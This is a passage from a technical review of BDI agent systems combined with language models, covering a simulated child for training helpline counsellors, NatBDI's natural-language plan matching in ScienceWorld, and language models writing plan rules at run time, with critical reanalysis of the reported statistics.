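The prompt alone doesn't keep the model to the list. The system grew out of a master's thesis, *Combining LLMs with BDI Systems for Training Children's Helpline Counsellors*, in which Denga (2025) found in early trials that models sometimes invented intents. In the finished design, a message goes to the bypass if the rule-based part does not recognize its label, so an invented intent cannot change the child's beliefs. ChatBDI lacks this kind of simple runtime check.

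It cannot catch the opposite mistake, in which the model gives a familiar label to a message that fits none. This mistake is more harmful because an irrelevant remark then changes the child's beliefs. In the trials, GPT-4o never answered "unknown" when it should have, under any of three prompts, but only two messages required that answer, which is too few to show how often the mistake occurs.

The designers have the least control over the bypass. For ordinary replies the model is given four example sentences from a set that domain experts had reviewed, but in the bypass it has no examples, and the prompt that Denga prints has no slot for the earlier conversation. If a trainee asks whether the child has a brother, the model may invent one and deny a few messages later that he exists. The bypass also leaves the child's beliefs unchanged. A trainee might write something comforting that the classifier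 doesn't recognise and get a grateful answer, but the child's stored trust in the trainee would stay the same and the feedback would give the trainee no credit. Al Owayyed and colleagues do not report what share of messages went through the bypass, so it is hard to know how much of a typical conversation the rules governed.

### Why the model does not set the beliefs

The researchers also considered having the language model update the agent's beliefs. Denga tried this with Llama 3, Mistral and a GPT-4o model, using several prompts, but the models either broke the update rules or made up new belief values. The thesis gives no success rates for these trials.

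Al Owayyed and colleagues conclude, for more general reasons, that a language model should interact with a BDI system and not replace it. They write that language models are not explicitly trained to turn inputs into structured cognitive states made of numbers or symbols. The models are also sensitive to formatting, particular tokens and unusual prompts, such as those that contain negation.

This is thin and already old evidence about language models. A leading model of late 2026 would probably follow a table of increments without trouble. The design is still sensible, because once a message has a label, conventional code can add 0.1 to a stored number correctly every time, and a helpline trainer can read the rule and change it. A more interesting alternative would be to have a model judge directly, without a label, how much a message should raise the child's trust. The model might distinguish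 real warmth from a stock phrase, but trainers could no longer say in advance what a trainee has to do to succeed.

### The test of the scripts

Al Owayyed and colleagues first tested the language model's output on prepared material, with four coders: a medical student, a computer science graduate and two master's students in computer science. To test understanding, the coders, the language model and the old classifier each labelled 12 messages containing 14 intents. The language model found all 14, the median coder 13 and the old classifier 12. The researchers estimated a 0.87 probability that the model was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a negligible margin.

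The item-by-item results in the thesis make this look less impressive. Two of the 12 messages contained two intents each, and the old classifier's only errors were missing one intent in each of those. The two systems did equally well on the other ten. The final prompt also asks the language model for a single intent, so in use it would presumably miss the same two. One of the answers counted as correct is also doubtful. The message asked what the child would say to the bullies if it could speak to them, but the researchers' label means asking whether the child has responded to the bullying. Both programs chose that label, which none of the four coders had chosen.

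Even if the twelve messages were a random sample of what trainees write, a perfect score on them would be compatible with an error rate of up to 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

The coders rated 24 replies on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing where each came from. The 16 replies by the language model averaged 6.30 and the eight hand-written ones 6.28. The probability of non-inferiority, meaning that the generated replies are not worse by more than a set margin, was 0.70, which the researchers call "some support". Researchers who claim non-inferiority usually want the chance of a worse result to be 5% or less, and here it was 30%.

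The average of 6.30 also combines two kinds of reply. In Denga's tables, the guided replies, which had examples to imitate, score 6.50, and the scores for bypass replies average about 6.11. The guided replies therefore scored higher than the hand-written texts, and the bypass replies scored lower. Part of the gap may come from the messages, since the bypass had to answer those that the old system couldn't match, and it is hard to answer a question about the weather in a way that fits a conversation about bullying. The coders also agreed poorly with one another. But Al Owayyed and colleagues write in their abstract that all three components were non-inferior to human-crafted responses, and they did not test the bypass separately.

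### The experiment with users

In early 2025 the researchers recruited 37 people through Prolific, an online panel. All had at least a bachelor's degree, as new helpline volunteers typically do. Each watched a short video about the Five Phase Model and then counselled two virtual children for 15 minutes each, one with the language model and one without, in random order. The researchers had planned to use Llama 3, but their server could not run it, so they used the lighter Llama 3.2. Because Llama 3.2 was slow, they delayed the rule-based child's answers to match, and both children took 15 to 25 seconds to reply.

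Participants rated each child on a scale from −3 to +3. The posterior probability in the table is the probability, given the data, that the version with the language model is truly better on average.

| Measure | With language model | Rules only | Posterior probability | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.975 | 0.04 |
| Natural behaviour | 0.14 | −0.19 | 0.905 | 0.18 |
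| Engagement | 2.01 | 1.84 | 0.845 | 0.29 |
| Attitude | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.988 | 0.02 |
| Overall experience | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.991 | 0.01 |

When asked to choose, 26 of the 37 participants preferred the child with the language model. This preference was more common among those who met it second (79%) than among those who met it first (61%).

People clearly liked this version better, but the result for engagement is weak. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.149 to 0.465, which includes zero. Before the experiment, the researchers had registered a conventional test with a cutoff of p < 0.05, and engagement does not meet it. The paper reports the Bayesian analysis in the main text and the p-values in a footnote. The two analyses carry nearly the same information, so "some support" and "not significant" describe the same result. When the prior adds nothing, the posterior probability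 is about 1 − p/2, which for engagement gives 0.855.

Descriptions of the engagement result have become more favourable over time. In March 2025 Denga wrote that the experiment found no support for the hypothesis about engagement. The conference paper that September reported "some support". In the summary of his 2026 dissertation, Al Owayyed lists engagement among the things that improved, without qualification. The researchers suggest that engagement had little room to rise because both versions scored high. This is a plausible explanation for why they found no clear effect, but it is not evidence of an effect.

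The experiment measured impressions, not learning. Al Owayyed tested learning in a separate randomised trial of the training system with 346 people. Practising with the simulated child improved learning outcomes, and adding feedback improved them further. His summary describes that training as rule-based, so the results don't apply to the newer version, which uses a language model. He also interviewed helpline experts about the newer version, and they described both benefits and concerns.

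In the conference paper, Al Owayyed and colleagues also conclude that the hybrid "maintained pedagogical control over the conversational structure". The design supports this conclusion whenever the program recognises an intent, because the rules then decide what the child wants. Neither study measured whether the generated replies matched that desire, or whether trainees who skipped a phase faced the consequences. Participants complained of abrupt endings three times with the language model and seven times without it. The language model may have made the endings smoother, or the child may have left less often when it should have.

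### A valid label can be the wrong one

A closed list makes the simulated child's errors easier to anticipate. The coders worked from a list of 38 intents, which is short enough for a designer to decide how each intent should affect the child's beliefs. Nobody can do that for every message ChatBDI might produce. Choosing a label is also easier than composing a logical term with six arguments, so high accuracy here would not suggest that the same model could compose the terms ChatBDI needs.

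The list does not ensure that the chosen intent is correct. One participant opened with a greeting, some thanks and a question about how the child was doing. The child, called Daisy in this session, answered only with her name, as if the message had been just a greeting. A greeting is a valid intent, so every later step could follow the rules perfectly even if that choice was wrong.

Later the same participant asked in one message when the bullying had started and how often it happened, and Daisy answered both questions. The model that writes the replies receives the whole message, but the stored beliefs can reflect at most one of the questions. Because the trainee's feedback comes from those beliefs, it can understate how well the conversation went.

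Such errors also accumulate, because the beliefs carry over from one message to the next. If the classifier is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it labels all of 20 messages correctly is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Many of the mistakes would shift a belief by only 0.1 and do little harm. Others, such as a false report that the trainee has asked about the child's wish, can immediately change the active desire. The log would then accurately show which belief changed and by how much, but the trainee would learn the wrong lesson from it.

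The closed list limits Lilobot to one kind of conversation, because people wrote its intents, rules and thresholds for bullying. Al Owayyed and colleagues suggest building similar agents for other training, such as calming an aggressive person or persuading someone to get vaccinated. They write that the language model would save work on example messages and varied replies, but designers would still have to create the rule-based model of each new character.

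## Judging whether a plan applies in NatBDI

In ChatBDI and the simulated child, a language model converts ordinary sentences into the symbols or labels that the agent's rules use. NatBDI doesn't need this step because its beliefs and plans are English sentences. Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024) presented the design in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* at AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents. Its language model is a small classifier that compares two sentences and generates no text. The interpreter uses the results of these comparisons to decide which plan rules apply.

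The beer robot matches symbols exactly, so a programmer who mistakenly writes `in_fridge(beer)` instead of `available(beer,fridge)` gets no match. NatBDI can match different wordings of the same fact, but its test of a context condition can be wrong in ways that nobody can find by reading the program.

### Beliefs and plans as sentences

NatBDI works in text environments, which are simulated worlds where the agent reads descriptions and types commands. Ichida and colleagues used ScienceWorld, a benchmark that Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built to test scientific reasoning at an elementary school level. The agent moves between rooms and carries out tasks such as boiling water or finding a living thing.

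When the agent enters the kitchen, it receives a paragraph describing the room: a bowl of fruit on the counter, a closed cupboard, a closed freezer, and a thermometer that reads 10 degrees. NatBDI splits the paragraph into sentences and stores each one as a belief. It does the same with the reported effects of the agent's last action and the list of things the agent is carrying.

Jason adds and removes beliefs one by one, whereas NatBDI replaces its whole list of beliefs with the new description after each action. This prevents contradictions, since the sentence about the closed cupboard disappears once the agent has opened the door. But an agent that steps into the hallway also loses all its beliefs about the cupboard. Ichida and colleagues propose a memory component as future work.

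A plan rule has the same three parts as in Jason, with fixed English keywords in place of punctuation. This one, slightly reworded and with comments added, fetches a metal pot:

```
IF your task is to get the metal pot     // triggering event
CONSIDERING you are in the kitchen       // context condition
  AND you see a closed cupboard          // second context sentence
THEN:
  open the cupboard,                     // body: two actions
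  take the metal pot
```

A second plan rule, for melting water, begins its body with `PLAN TO get the metal pot`. The keyword `PLAN TO` marks a subgoal, as the exclamation mark does in Jason. The interpreter puts the subgoal on a stack and looks for a plan rule that achieves it. Without the keyword, the interpreter would send the line to the environment as a command.

Ichida and colleagues want people who don't know an agent programming language to be able to write such rules. They can choose their own wording mainly in the context sentences, because the lines of the body have to be commands that the environment accepts. According to *PACE* (2026), a later paper that uses ScienceWorld, a rejected command changes nothing but still uses up a step. So whoever writes a rule needs to know the commands, even if the rule reads like ordinary instructions.

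### Testing a context sentence by sentence

The verdicts come from natural language inference, a standard task in language processing. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise.

Here, a hypothesis "follows" from a premise if an ordinary reader would accept the inference, which is a looser standard than logical consequence. In an example from Ichida and colleagues, the premise is that airlines in a poll saw their costs grow, and the hypothesis is that companies in the poll reported higher costs. Most readers would accept this, although a company can see its costs grow without reporting it. This looseness lets NatBDI match different wordings, but it also means that the verdict has no exact definition against which someone could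 prove the model correct.

In NatBDI, the premise is a belief and the hypothesis is a context sentence. The main experiments use a version of RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) trained on MultiNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. NatBDI treats both "contradiction" and "neutral" as a failure to match, so for a rule that requires a working stove, a belief that the stove is broken has the same effect as no belief about the stove.

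Let $B$ be the set of beliefs and $C$ the set of context sentences in a plan rule, and let $\mathrm{nli}(b,c)$ be true when the model classifies the pair as entailment. The rule applies when

$$\bigwedge_{c\in C}\;\bigvee_{b\in B}\;\mathrm{nli}(b,c)$$

is true. In words, the context holds if, for every context sentence, there is at least one belief that the model classifies as entailing it.

The paper uses two beliefs to work through the rule for the metal pot. Each row below is a context sentence, and the two middle columns are the beliefs.

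| Context sentence | "this room is called the kitchen" | "you see a cupboard, the cupboard door is closed" | At least one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you are in the kitchen" | true | false | true |
| "you see a closed cupboard" | false | true | true |

The verdicts form a two-by-two matrix. The interpreter takes the "or" of each row and then the "and" of the results:

$$\begin{pmatrix}T & F\\ F & T\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}T\lor F\\ F\lor T\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}T\\ T\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;T\land T = T$$

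The rule applies, so the agent may open the cupboard. If the door were already open, the second row should contain two F's and the rule would not apply.

A developer who logs this matrix can see which belief satisfied which condition, which is more than a single prompt to a large model would reveal. But the log doesn't show why RoBERTa gave a verdict, such as a wrong T, because the reason is in the model's weights.

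### Facts that need two beliefs

The formula tests each belief separately, so it misses any context sentence that follows only from two beliefs together. Suppose the agent believes that the metal pot is in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen. A rule that requires the metal pot to be in the kitchen ought to apply, but neither belief alone implies this. Both verdicts should be "neutral", so the formula would exclude the rule.

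The paper's worked example comes close to this problem. ScienceWorld's description mentions the cupboard in one sentence and the closed door in the next, and the example joins them into one belief. If the program had stored them separately, neither would strictly entail that the agent sees a closed cupboard, because the first doesn't mention the door and the second doesn't mention seeing anything. RoBERTa might still accept the second, since it doesn't judge entailment strictly. Even so, whether a plan applies can depend on how the program splits a paragraph into beliefs.

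NatBDI can't judge some other conditions for the same reason. The beer robot derives `too_much(beer)` by counting today's records, and no single record entails that the owner has had too much. Its main rule also uses Jason's `not`, which succeeds when the agent can't derive something. NatBDI's template has only `AND`. A developer can write "the owner has not had too much beer" as a context sentence, but it will hold only if the model finds a belief that entails it, not merely because there is no belief to the contrary.

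Existing methods can combine facts. *Nellie* (2022) describes a question-answering program that, like NatBDI, compares a hypothesis with single facts by natural language inference, but can also split the hypothesis into smaller statements and try to prove each one. For the pot, these could be the two beliefs above. Ichida and colleagues cite a model by Peter Clark and others that draws conclusions from several sentences at once, but NatBDI doesn't use it. A present-day large model could read the whole belief list together with the context. It would probably catch most of these cases, but the matrix would be lost, because one verdict on thirty beliefs doesn't show which ones mattered.

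### False matches

The "or" in the formula creates a problem in the opposite direction. A context sentence that nothing supports should fail, but a single wrong verdict is enough to make it hold, and every belief is another chance for one. If the model wrongly reports entailment for 1% of unrelated pairs, the agent has 30 beliefs and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

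$$1-0.99^{30}\approx 0.26$$

If each pairing of a belief with a plan's context has an independent 1% chance of being misjudged, the chance of at least one error is about 10% with 10 beliefs and about 63% with 100. A low error rate on single pairs can therefore still produce a bad test of a context.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that confuses the cupboard with the freezer will do so whenever both words come up, while other sentences may never cause trouble. If the error rate per pair is fixed at 1%, this clustering lowers the chance that a given context sentence gets a false match. With 30 beliefs, that chance can't exceed 30%, the sum of the individual error rates, however the errors are related. But clustering also means that a few plan rules may misfire most of the time.

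A rule with two unsupported context sentences applies wrongly only if the model falsely matches both, which under the same assumptions happens about 7% of the time. Developers could therefore add conditions as a safeguard, but each one gives the model another chance to miss a condition that is true. If the model recognises each supported sentence 95% of the time, independently, a rule with four of them applies in only 81% of the cases where it should. Rules for walking from room to room are the most exposed to false matches, because their context consists only of the agent's previous location.

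The 1% is an illustration. RoBERTa-large gets 9.2% of MultiNLI's test pairs wrong, but those pairs are probably harder than most of NatBDI's, which may pair a sentence about a freezer with one about the name of a room. Ichida and colleagues count 1,076 sentence pairs processed in one task and 790 in the other. The paper doesn't report the rates of false matches and misses, but someone could measure them by labeling that many pairs by hand in a day or two.

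NatBDI discards old beliefs, which limits false matches by keeping the list of beliefs short. The planned memory would make the list longer. Ichida and colleagues discuss this growth as a matter of scale and suggest pruning irrelevant information. Pruning would also limit false matches if the program could identify what is irrelevant, but that too requires judging meaning.

### When no plan applies

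If no plan rule applies, or a plan fails partway, NatBDI uses a fallback policy, a neural network called a Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN). Ichida and colleagues trained it separately for each task by reinforcement learning. Given the current events and beliefs, it picks one action. The interpreter wraps the action in a plan with a one-line body, so that it passes through the rest of the cycle like any other plan. The agent gives up after 50 turns of using the fallback policy.

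Wrapping the fallback policy's action in a one-line plan makes it look like a plan rule, but it doesn't include a reason for the action, which a developer could learn by reading a plan rule. In the beer robot, somebody also wrote the rule for handling failures, so the robot apologises to its owner instead of experimenting.

### Two tasks in ScienceWorld

ScienceWorld has 30 types of task, and Ichida and colleagues tested two. In "find-non-living-thing", the agent has to pick up any non-living object and put it in a specified container. In "melt", it has to find a substance, put it in a suitable vessel, and heat it with a working device. Each task has variations that change the objects and their locations. The researchers ran 75 variations of the first task and nine of the second, with plan libraries of different sizes.

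| Task | Plan rules | Average score (0 to 1) | Actions from plan rules | Actions from fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 50.00 |
| Find | 8 | 0.75 | 3.33 | 38.00 |
| Find | 15 | 0.84 | 6.25 | 24.00 |
| Find | 23 | 0.91 | 7.64 | 13.33 |
| Find | 30 | 0.98 | 9.19 | 4.00 |
| Melt | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 50.00 |
| Melt | 4 | 0.14 | 5.11 | 44.44 |
| Melt | 7 | 0.36 | 10.89 | 33.33 |
| Melt | 10 | 0.57 | 17.11 | 22.22 |
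| Melt | 13 | 0.67 | 20.89 | 16.67 |

For melt, the figures in the last column are eight, six, four and three ninths of 50. The fallback policy therefore probably took over in eight, six, four and three of the nine runs, and used all 50 of its turns each time. The scores are consistent with this. With 13 rules, completing the task in the six runs without the fallback would give an average score of 6/9, or 0.67, which matches the reported average. So the plan rules apparently completed the task in six variations and scored close to zero in the other three, where the fallback policy didn't complete it either.

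By the same arithmetic, the fallback seems to have taken over in six of the 75 runs of the easier task with the full library. The rules would then have finished the other 69 runs, or 92%. The average score was higher, at 0.98, because ScienceWorld gives points for completing part of a task, and in this one the agent gets half the points for picking up a suitable object. That also explains most of the 0.66 that the fallback policy scored on its own.

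Ichida and colleagues attribute the failures in the melt task to variations that the rules don't cover, such as a broken stove. They had hoped the fallback policy would handle these, but it had learned too little about melting, and further training made no visible difference.

The large rise from 0.03 to 0.67 is weak evidence about how well NatBDI reasons, because the agent had a great deal of help. The researchers derived its plan rules from annotated solutions supplied by ScienceWorld's creators. They generated the rules for moving between rooms automatically, by searching for nearly optimal routes and recording them. The paper doesn't say whether the solutions came from the same variations as the tests. The result is a fair argument for letting people instruct agents, since an agent with worked solutions did better than one that had to discover them by trial and error.

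The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of natural language inference. Ichida and colleagues would have needed to test a version with the same plan rules and a conventional matcher. Because ScienceWorld is a program, it describes a closed cupboard in much the same words each time, so a few dozen text patterns might have worked as well as RoBERTa.

The paper reports a measure of how much the matched sentences differ in wording, but defines it in two incompatible ways, first as the number of words that a belief and a context sentence share, then as the number of words in the belief that are missing from the context sentence. The average for find, with RoBERTa, is 0.40. Under the first definition, most matched pairs would have no word in common, which is hard to believe when rules and beliefs mention the same rooms and objects. Under the second, every word in most matched beliefs would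 also appear in the context sentence, so matching them would be easy.

### The same plans with a different model

A more informative experiment kept the full plan libraries and changed only the inference model.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Score, find | Score, melt | Errors per run, melt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
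| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The best model is less than nine percentage points more accurate than the worst, but the agent's score on the melt task is nearly three times as high with it. Melting something requires a series of subgoals, and the interpreter has to find an applicable rule for each. If it misses one, the decomposition aborts and the agent can't reach the later subgoals. The agent used an average of 5.67 plan rules per melt run with RoBERTa and about 3.6 with either of the smaller models.

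If a run can have at most one such error, MiniLM had no error-free runs among the nine melt runs, BERT had three and RoBERTa had six. Nine runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for RoBERTa's success rate is about 30% to 93%. The order of the models is more certain than the size of the gap, because it is the same in the 75 runs of the easier task, where, under the same assumption, MiniLM had 47 error-free runs, BERT 60 and RoBERTa 69.

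The three NatBDI agents behave very differently even though they have identical rules, which a developer could read from beginning to end. This is the paper's most important result for anyone who hopes to reason about NatBDI from its plan library. The meaning of the rules depends on a model outside them, so replacing that model, even with a better one, changes the program.

### ScienceWorld since then

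The scores are now out of date. Ichida and colleagues chose melt because every method they knew of did badly on it. In October 2025, Si, Zhao and colleagues reported in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* that GPT-5, without training for the purpose, averaged 87.6 points out of 100 on the benchmark's "seen" scenarios and 88.2 on its "unseen" ones. Adding a planner they had trained to write a global plan for each task raised the scores by about two points.

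According to *PACE*, the points measure progress through a fixed series of subgoals, and a task counts as solved only at 100, so a score of 88 does not mean that the model solved 88% of the tasks. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 60 tasks, two of each type. A plain ReAct agent averaged 43.4 points but solved only 25.0% of the tasks, while the best method averaged 75.5 and solved 71.7%.

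In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used 271 ScienceWorld test tasks from all 30 types and counted only complete solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.6% of the tasks unaided, and 78.9% with a second model that had learned how ScienceWorld behaves and warned it when an action was likely to make no progress.

Newer models appear to need less help. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 157 planning tasks covering scientific procedures from ScienceWorld, household tasks and navigation. OpenAI's Astra solved 80.3%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 70.1% and Anthropic's Fable 63.7%.

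None of these averages is specific to melt, and the set-ups differ from NatBDI's and from each other. Still, general models now do well across the whole benchmark without hand-written plan rules, so a high score is no longer a reason to build an agent like NatBDI. The remaining reason, which its designers also gave, is that people can read its plans and decide in advance how it should act.

### What supports the claims

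Ichida and colleagues claim that NatBDI's mental state is open to scrutiny, that plans written by people make agents more controllable, and that such plans help to avoid unintended behaviour. They do not claim to have verified NatBDI formally. The paper contains no proof and no user study, so any support for the three claims has to come from the design or the task scores.

Ichida and colleagues introduce NatBDI as an alternative to agents that rely entirely on opaque models, and its design partly supports the claim about scrutiny. The belief base is a list of short English sentences that anyone can check against the description of the room, and the plan rules are equally easy to read. But even with the full library, the fallback policy, which is an opaque model, chose 16.67 of the average 37.56 actions (44%) in melt, their hardest test, and about 30% in the easier task. These actions have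 no readable reason.

It is also unclear whether having the agent's beliefs in English makes the agent easier or harder for people to understand. Someone who reads `available(beer,fridge)` knows that the program will match it exactly, but someone who reads "you see a closed cupboard" will naturally assume that the agent interprets the sentence as a person would. The differences between MiniLM and RoBERTa show that this assumption is unsafe. Only an experiment with users could settle the question, for example by asking them to predict which rule the agent will choose.

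The task scores offer some support for controllability. As the researchers added rules, the agent took more of its actions from them and finished more tasks, so the rules clearly influence what it does. Developers can use rules to get the agent to do something, but NatBDI gives them no way to prohibit an action. For example, melting can involve a stove or a blast furnace. A developer who considers the furnace dangerous can leave it out of every plan rule, but the fallback policy may still use it when no rule applies.

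The scores provide no evidence for the claim about unintended behaviour, because they measure only progress towards the goal. An agent that opened every cupboard and left the stove on could get full marks. A suitable test would put the agent in situations where a certain rule must not apply and count how often the agent applies it anyway. The calculation with 30 beliefs gives some reason to expect such errors.

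Ichida and colleagues also present English plans as easier for non-experts to write, but their experiments included no non-experts, and they prepared all the rules themselves. A later BDI agent has a language model write plans of this kind, so it does not depend on non-experts being able to write them.

Ichida's doctoral thesis (2025), *A BDI-based architecture for autonomous agents in textual environments*, uses stronger wording. Its abstract describes the result as "a transparent and human-understandable autonomous agent". The same sentence says that the experiments demonstrate gains in efficiency, but not that they demonstrate transparency.

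### A proposal to rebuild it

NatBDI's designers wrote its interpreter in Python. *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language*, a University of Manchester project proposal dated 4 January 2026, suggests reproducing the work in an established BDI framework, with Jason, Gwendolen and SimpleBDI as candidates. The first milestone is to find out which is easiest to extend with English beliefs and plans.

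The choice of language would affect verification. Gwendolen is a BDI language that already has a model checker, and a proof about a Gwendolen version could treat each output of the inference model as an unknown input. With any of the three languages, other people would already have used and examined the interpreter, so the main sources of doubt would be the inference model and the fallback policy.

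The proposal also calls for tests on more of ScienceWorld's tasks and, if time allows, an agent that asks a person what to do when no plan applies and adds the answer to its plan library. The answer would give a readable reason for the agent's next step, which the learned policy can't do, and the agent could reuse the new rule later. The inference model would still decide when the rule applies, so the agent might follow advice about one kitchen in another room where it makes no sense. The project does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

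## Writing new plans while the agent runs

When none of NatBDI's plan rules applies, a trained policy picks a single action, and the plan library doesn't change. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues instead had a language model write the missing plan rules, so that the agent could keep and reuse them. They presented this work, *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, at the 2025 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). Their prototype runs in JaKtA, a close relative of Jason that programmers use from within the general-purpose language Kotlin.

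Researchers had been adding planners to BDI agents for years before that. A classical planner needs a formal description of what must hold before each action and what changes after it. BDI programs rarely contain such descriptions, because an action like `open(fridge)` is only a name for some code that moves the robot's arm. But programmers tend to choose meaningful names, and a language model can often guess from a name what the action does. This saves the work of writing formal descriptions but loses the guarantee that a sound classical planner's plan is correct whenever the descriptions are. A language model can write a bad plan even when given perfect descriptions.

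### When the agent asks for new rules

A programmer can put the action `generate_plan` in the body of a plan rule to choose when the agent asks the language model for new rules. Anyone who reads the plan library can then see which goals depend on the model. The interpreter can also make the request itself when the agent has no plan for a goal, which would normally make the goal fail. Since a reply may take several seconds, Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan, so that the agent can continue with its others.

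Ciatto and colleagues write that the agent automatically requests a new plan from a language model when it has no *applicable* plan. Taken literally, this would be a bad idea. When the beer robot's owner reaches the daily limit, the context condition of the main rule fails and leaves no applicable plan, so the robot would ask a language model for another way to get the owner a beer.

Battistini's 2025 master's thesis, *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, has the same title as the conference paper and describes the prototype in detail. The prototype is more restrictive about requesting new rules. Its interpreter does so only if the library contains none for the triggering event. If the library contains rules for the event but their conditions fail, the interpreter only logs the failed conditions.

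### From a goal to a plan rule

Once the agent needs a plan, the program does the following:

1. It builds a prompt. This explains what a BDI agent is, what a plan rule consists of and how to format the answer. It then lists the agent's beliefs, goals and actions, with short English descriptions by the programmer. It includes beliefs that the agent could have but currently doesn't, such as an obstacle to the north, so that the model can write conditions about them.
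2. The language model replies with plan rules, each laid out as an event, a list of conditions and a list of operations. It adds a list of any goals and beliefs it has invented, with their meanings. The layout is based on YAML, a common format for configuration files, which language models have probably seen far more often than AgentSpeak(L).
3. A conventional parser converts the reply into JaKtA plan rules. If it can't read one of them, it records an error and keeps the rest.
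4. The interpreter adds the rules to the plan library and tries the goal again.
5. As the agent carries out a new rule, the interpreter tracks each step. If a step fails, it deletes the rule. It never deletes hand-written rules this way.

The paper's running example is a robot on a grid that perceives only the cells around it and can move to any of them that is free. It has the goal `reach(home)` and no plan rules, and home is not in sight. Ciatto and colleagues say that a good reply would contain rules like these (comments added):

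```
+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, here).              // already there
+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, Dir) <- move(Dir).  // in a nearby cell
+!reach(Obj) : not there_is(Obj, _)              // out of sight
   <- ?random_free_dir(Dir);                     // invented subgoal
      move(Dir);
      !reach(Obj).                               // start again
```

Because the rules use the variable `Obj` instead of `home`, the robot could also use them to reach a box. The question mark marks a test goal, which asks for information. This one is an invention, and the agent has no rule for it. When the robot gets to that line, it therefore makes a second request, and the reply could be:

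```
+?random_free_dir(Dir) : free(Dir) & Dir \== here.
```

The robot now has a direction, moves one cell, and tries `reach(home)` again until it finds home.

The new rule is short and readable, but like the beer robot's rule about the daily limit, it is wrong. Its name implies a random direction, but its condition only requires a direction that the agent believes is free, and a Prolog-style interpreter normally returns the first match. If the interpreter tries the directions in the order in which the paper lists them, a robot on an empty grid would go north to the edge and west to the corner, and then step east and west for ever, unless home happened to be nearby.

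The actual experiments avoided this because the environment Battistini describes has a ready-made action that returns a random free direction. The prototype could not have made the second request automatically anyway, because it makes automatic requests only for achievement goals such as `!reach(home)`, not for test goals.

An invented achievement goal can still trigger further plan requests, which is supposed to let the agent build a hierarchy of plans. There is no evidence yet that this works. In 360 runs of the grid task, Battistini found only eight in which the agent requested plans more than once (nine times in one run), and the agent did not reach home in any of them.

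### What the program enforces

Ciatto and colleagues place four constraints on the generated rules. The table compares them with the prompt and the program in Battistini's thesis.

| Constraint | In the prompt | In the program |
|---|---|---|
| No two rules have the same triggering event and the same context | Not stated | A newer rule replaces an older one that matches it |
| Rules reuse known goals and beliefs where these help | The prompt lists them | No check |
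| Rules may also use invented goals and beliefs | Stated, with a request to explain them | The agent adds them to its known terms |
| Rules use no actions unknown to the agent | Stated | No check on arrival, but the action fails when the agent tries it |

The ban on unknown actions is the most important of these for safety, and it holds in the sense that an action the model made up has no code behind it and can't do anything. However, the rule containing that action still enters the library, and the agent carries out all the steps before it. If the steps in a generated rule were to open the fridge, take a bottle and then `levitate`, the beer robot would take the bottle and then stop with the fridge still open. The program already puts the list of real actions in the prompt, so it could check each rule against that list before accepting it.

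The program keeps contexts distinct by overwriting any existing rule that has the same event and context as a new one. A reply can include rules for events other than the goal in question, and nothing in Battistini's description of the process prevents one of these from replacing a hand-written rule.

Compliance depends on the model wherever the program doesn't check its output. For example, the prompt includes an instruction to use every invented goal and belief, but in a sample reply that Battistini prints, DeepSeek V3 invents a goal called `explore()` and a belief called `visited(Location)` and uses neither. The instruction was plain and the prompt short, though the error is harmless.

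### Twenty runs on a grid

In the conference paper's experiment, the agent started without any plan rules and had to reach home on a grid with obstacles. Ciatto and colleagues ran the task five times with each of four models. The numbers of rules and misuses are averages per run, and the 95% intervals were added for this report.

| Model | Reached home | 95% interval for the success rate | Plan rules | Rules with variables | Misused goals | Misused beliefs |
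|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 0.5% to 72% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

Ciatto and colleagues call GPT-4.1's performance perfect, but five runs can't establish much. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ will succeed five times in a row with probability $p^5$, and

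$$0.48^5 \approx 0.025$$

so a model that fails more than half the time would still get a perfect score about once in 40 attempts. The ranking is just as uncertain. Only the difference between GPT-4.1 and Gemini reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only barely (p = 0.048 by Fisher's exact test), before any correction for the fact that four models give six pairs to compare.

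Battistini's 360 runs are more informative. They covered GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and two models not used in the conference paper, at three temperature settings and with three versions of the prompt. One version left out all the programmer's English descriptions, another included them, and the fullest added remarks, which are the programmer's advice about the environment and how to use the actions. Each percentage below comes from 28 to 30 runs and excludes runs with repeated requests.

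| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
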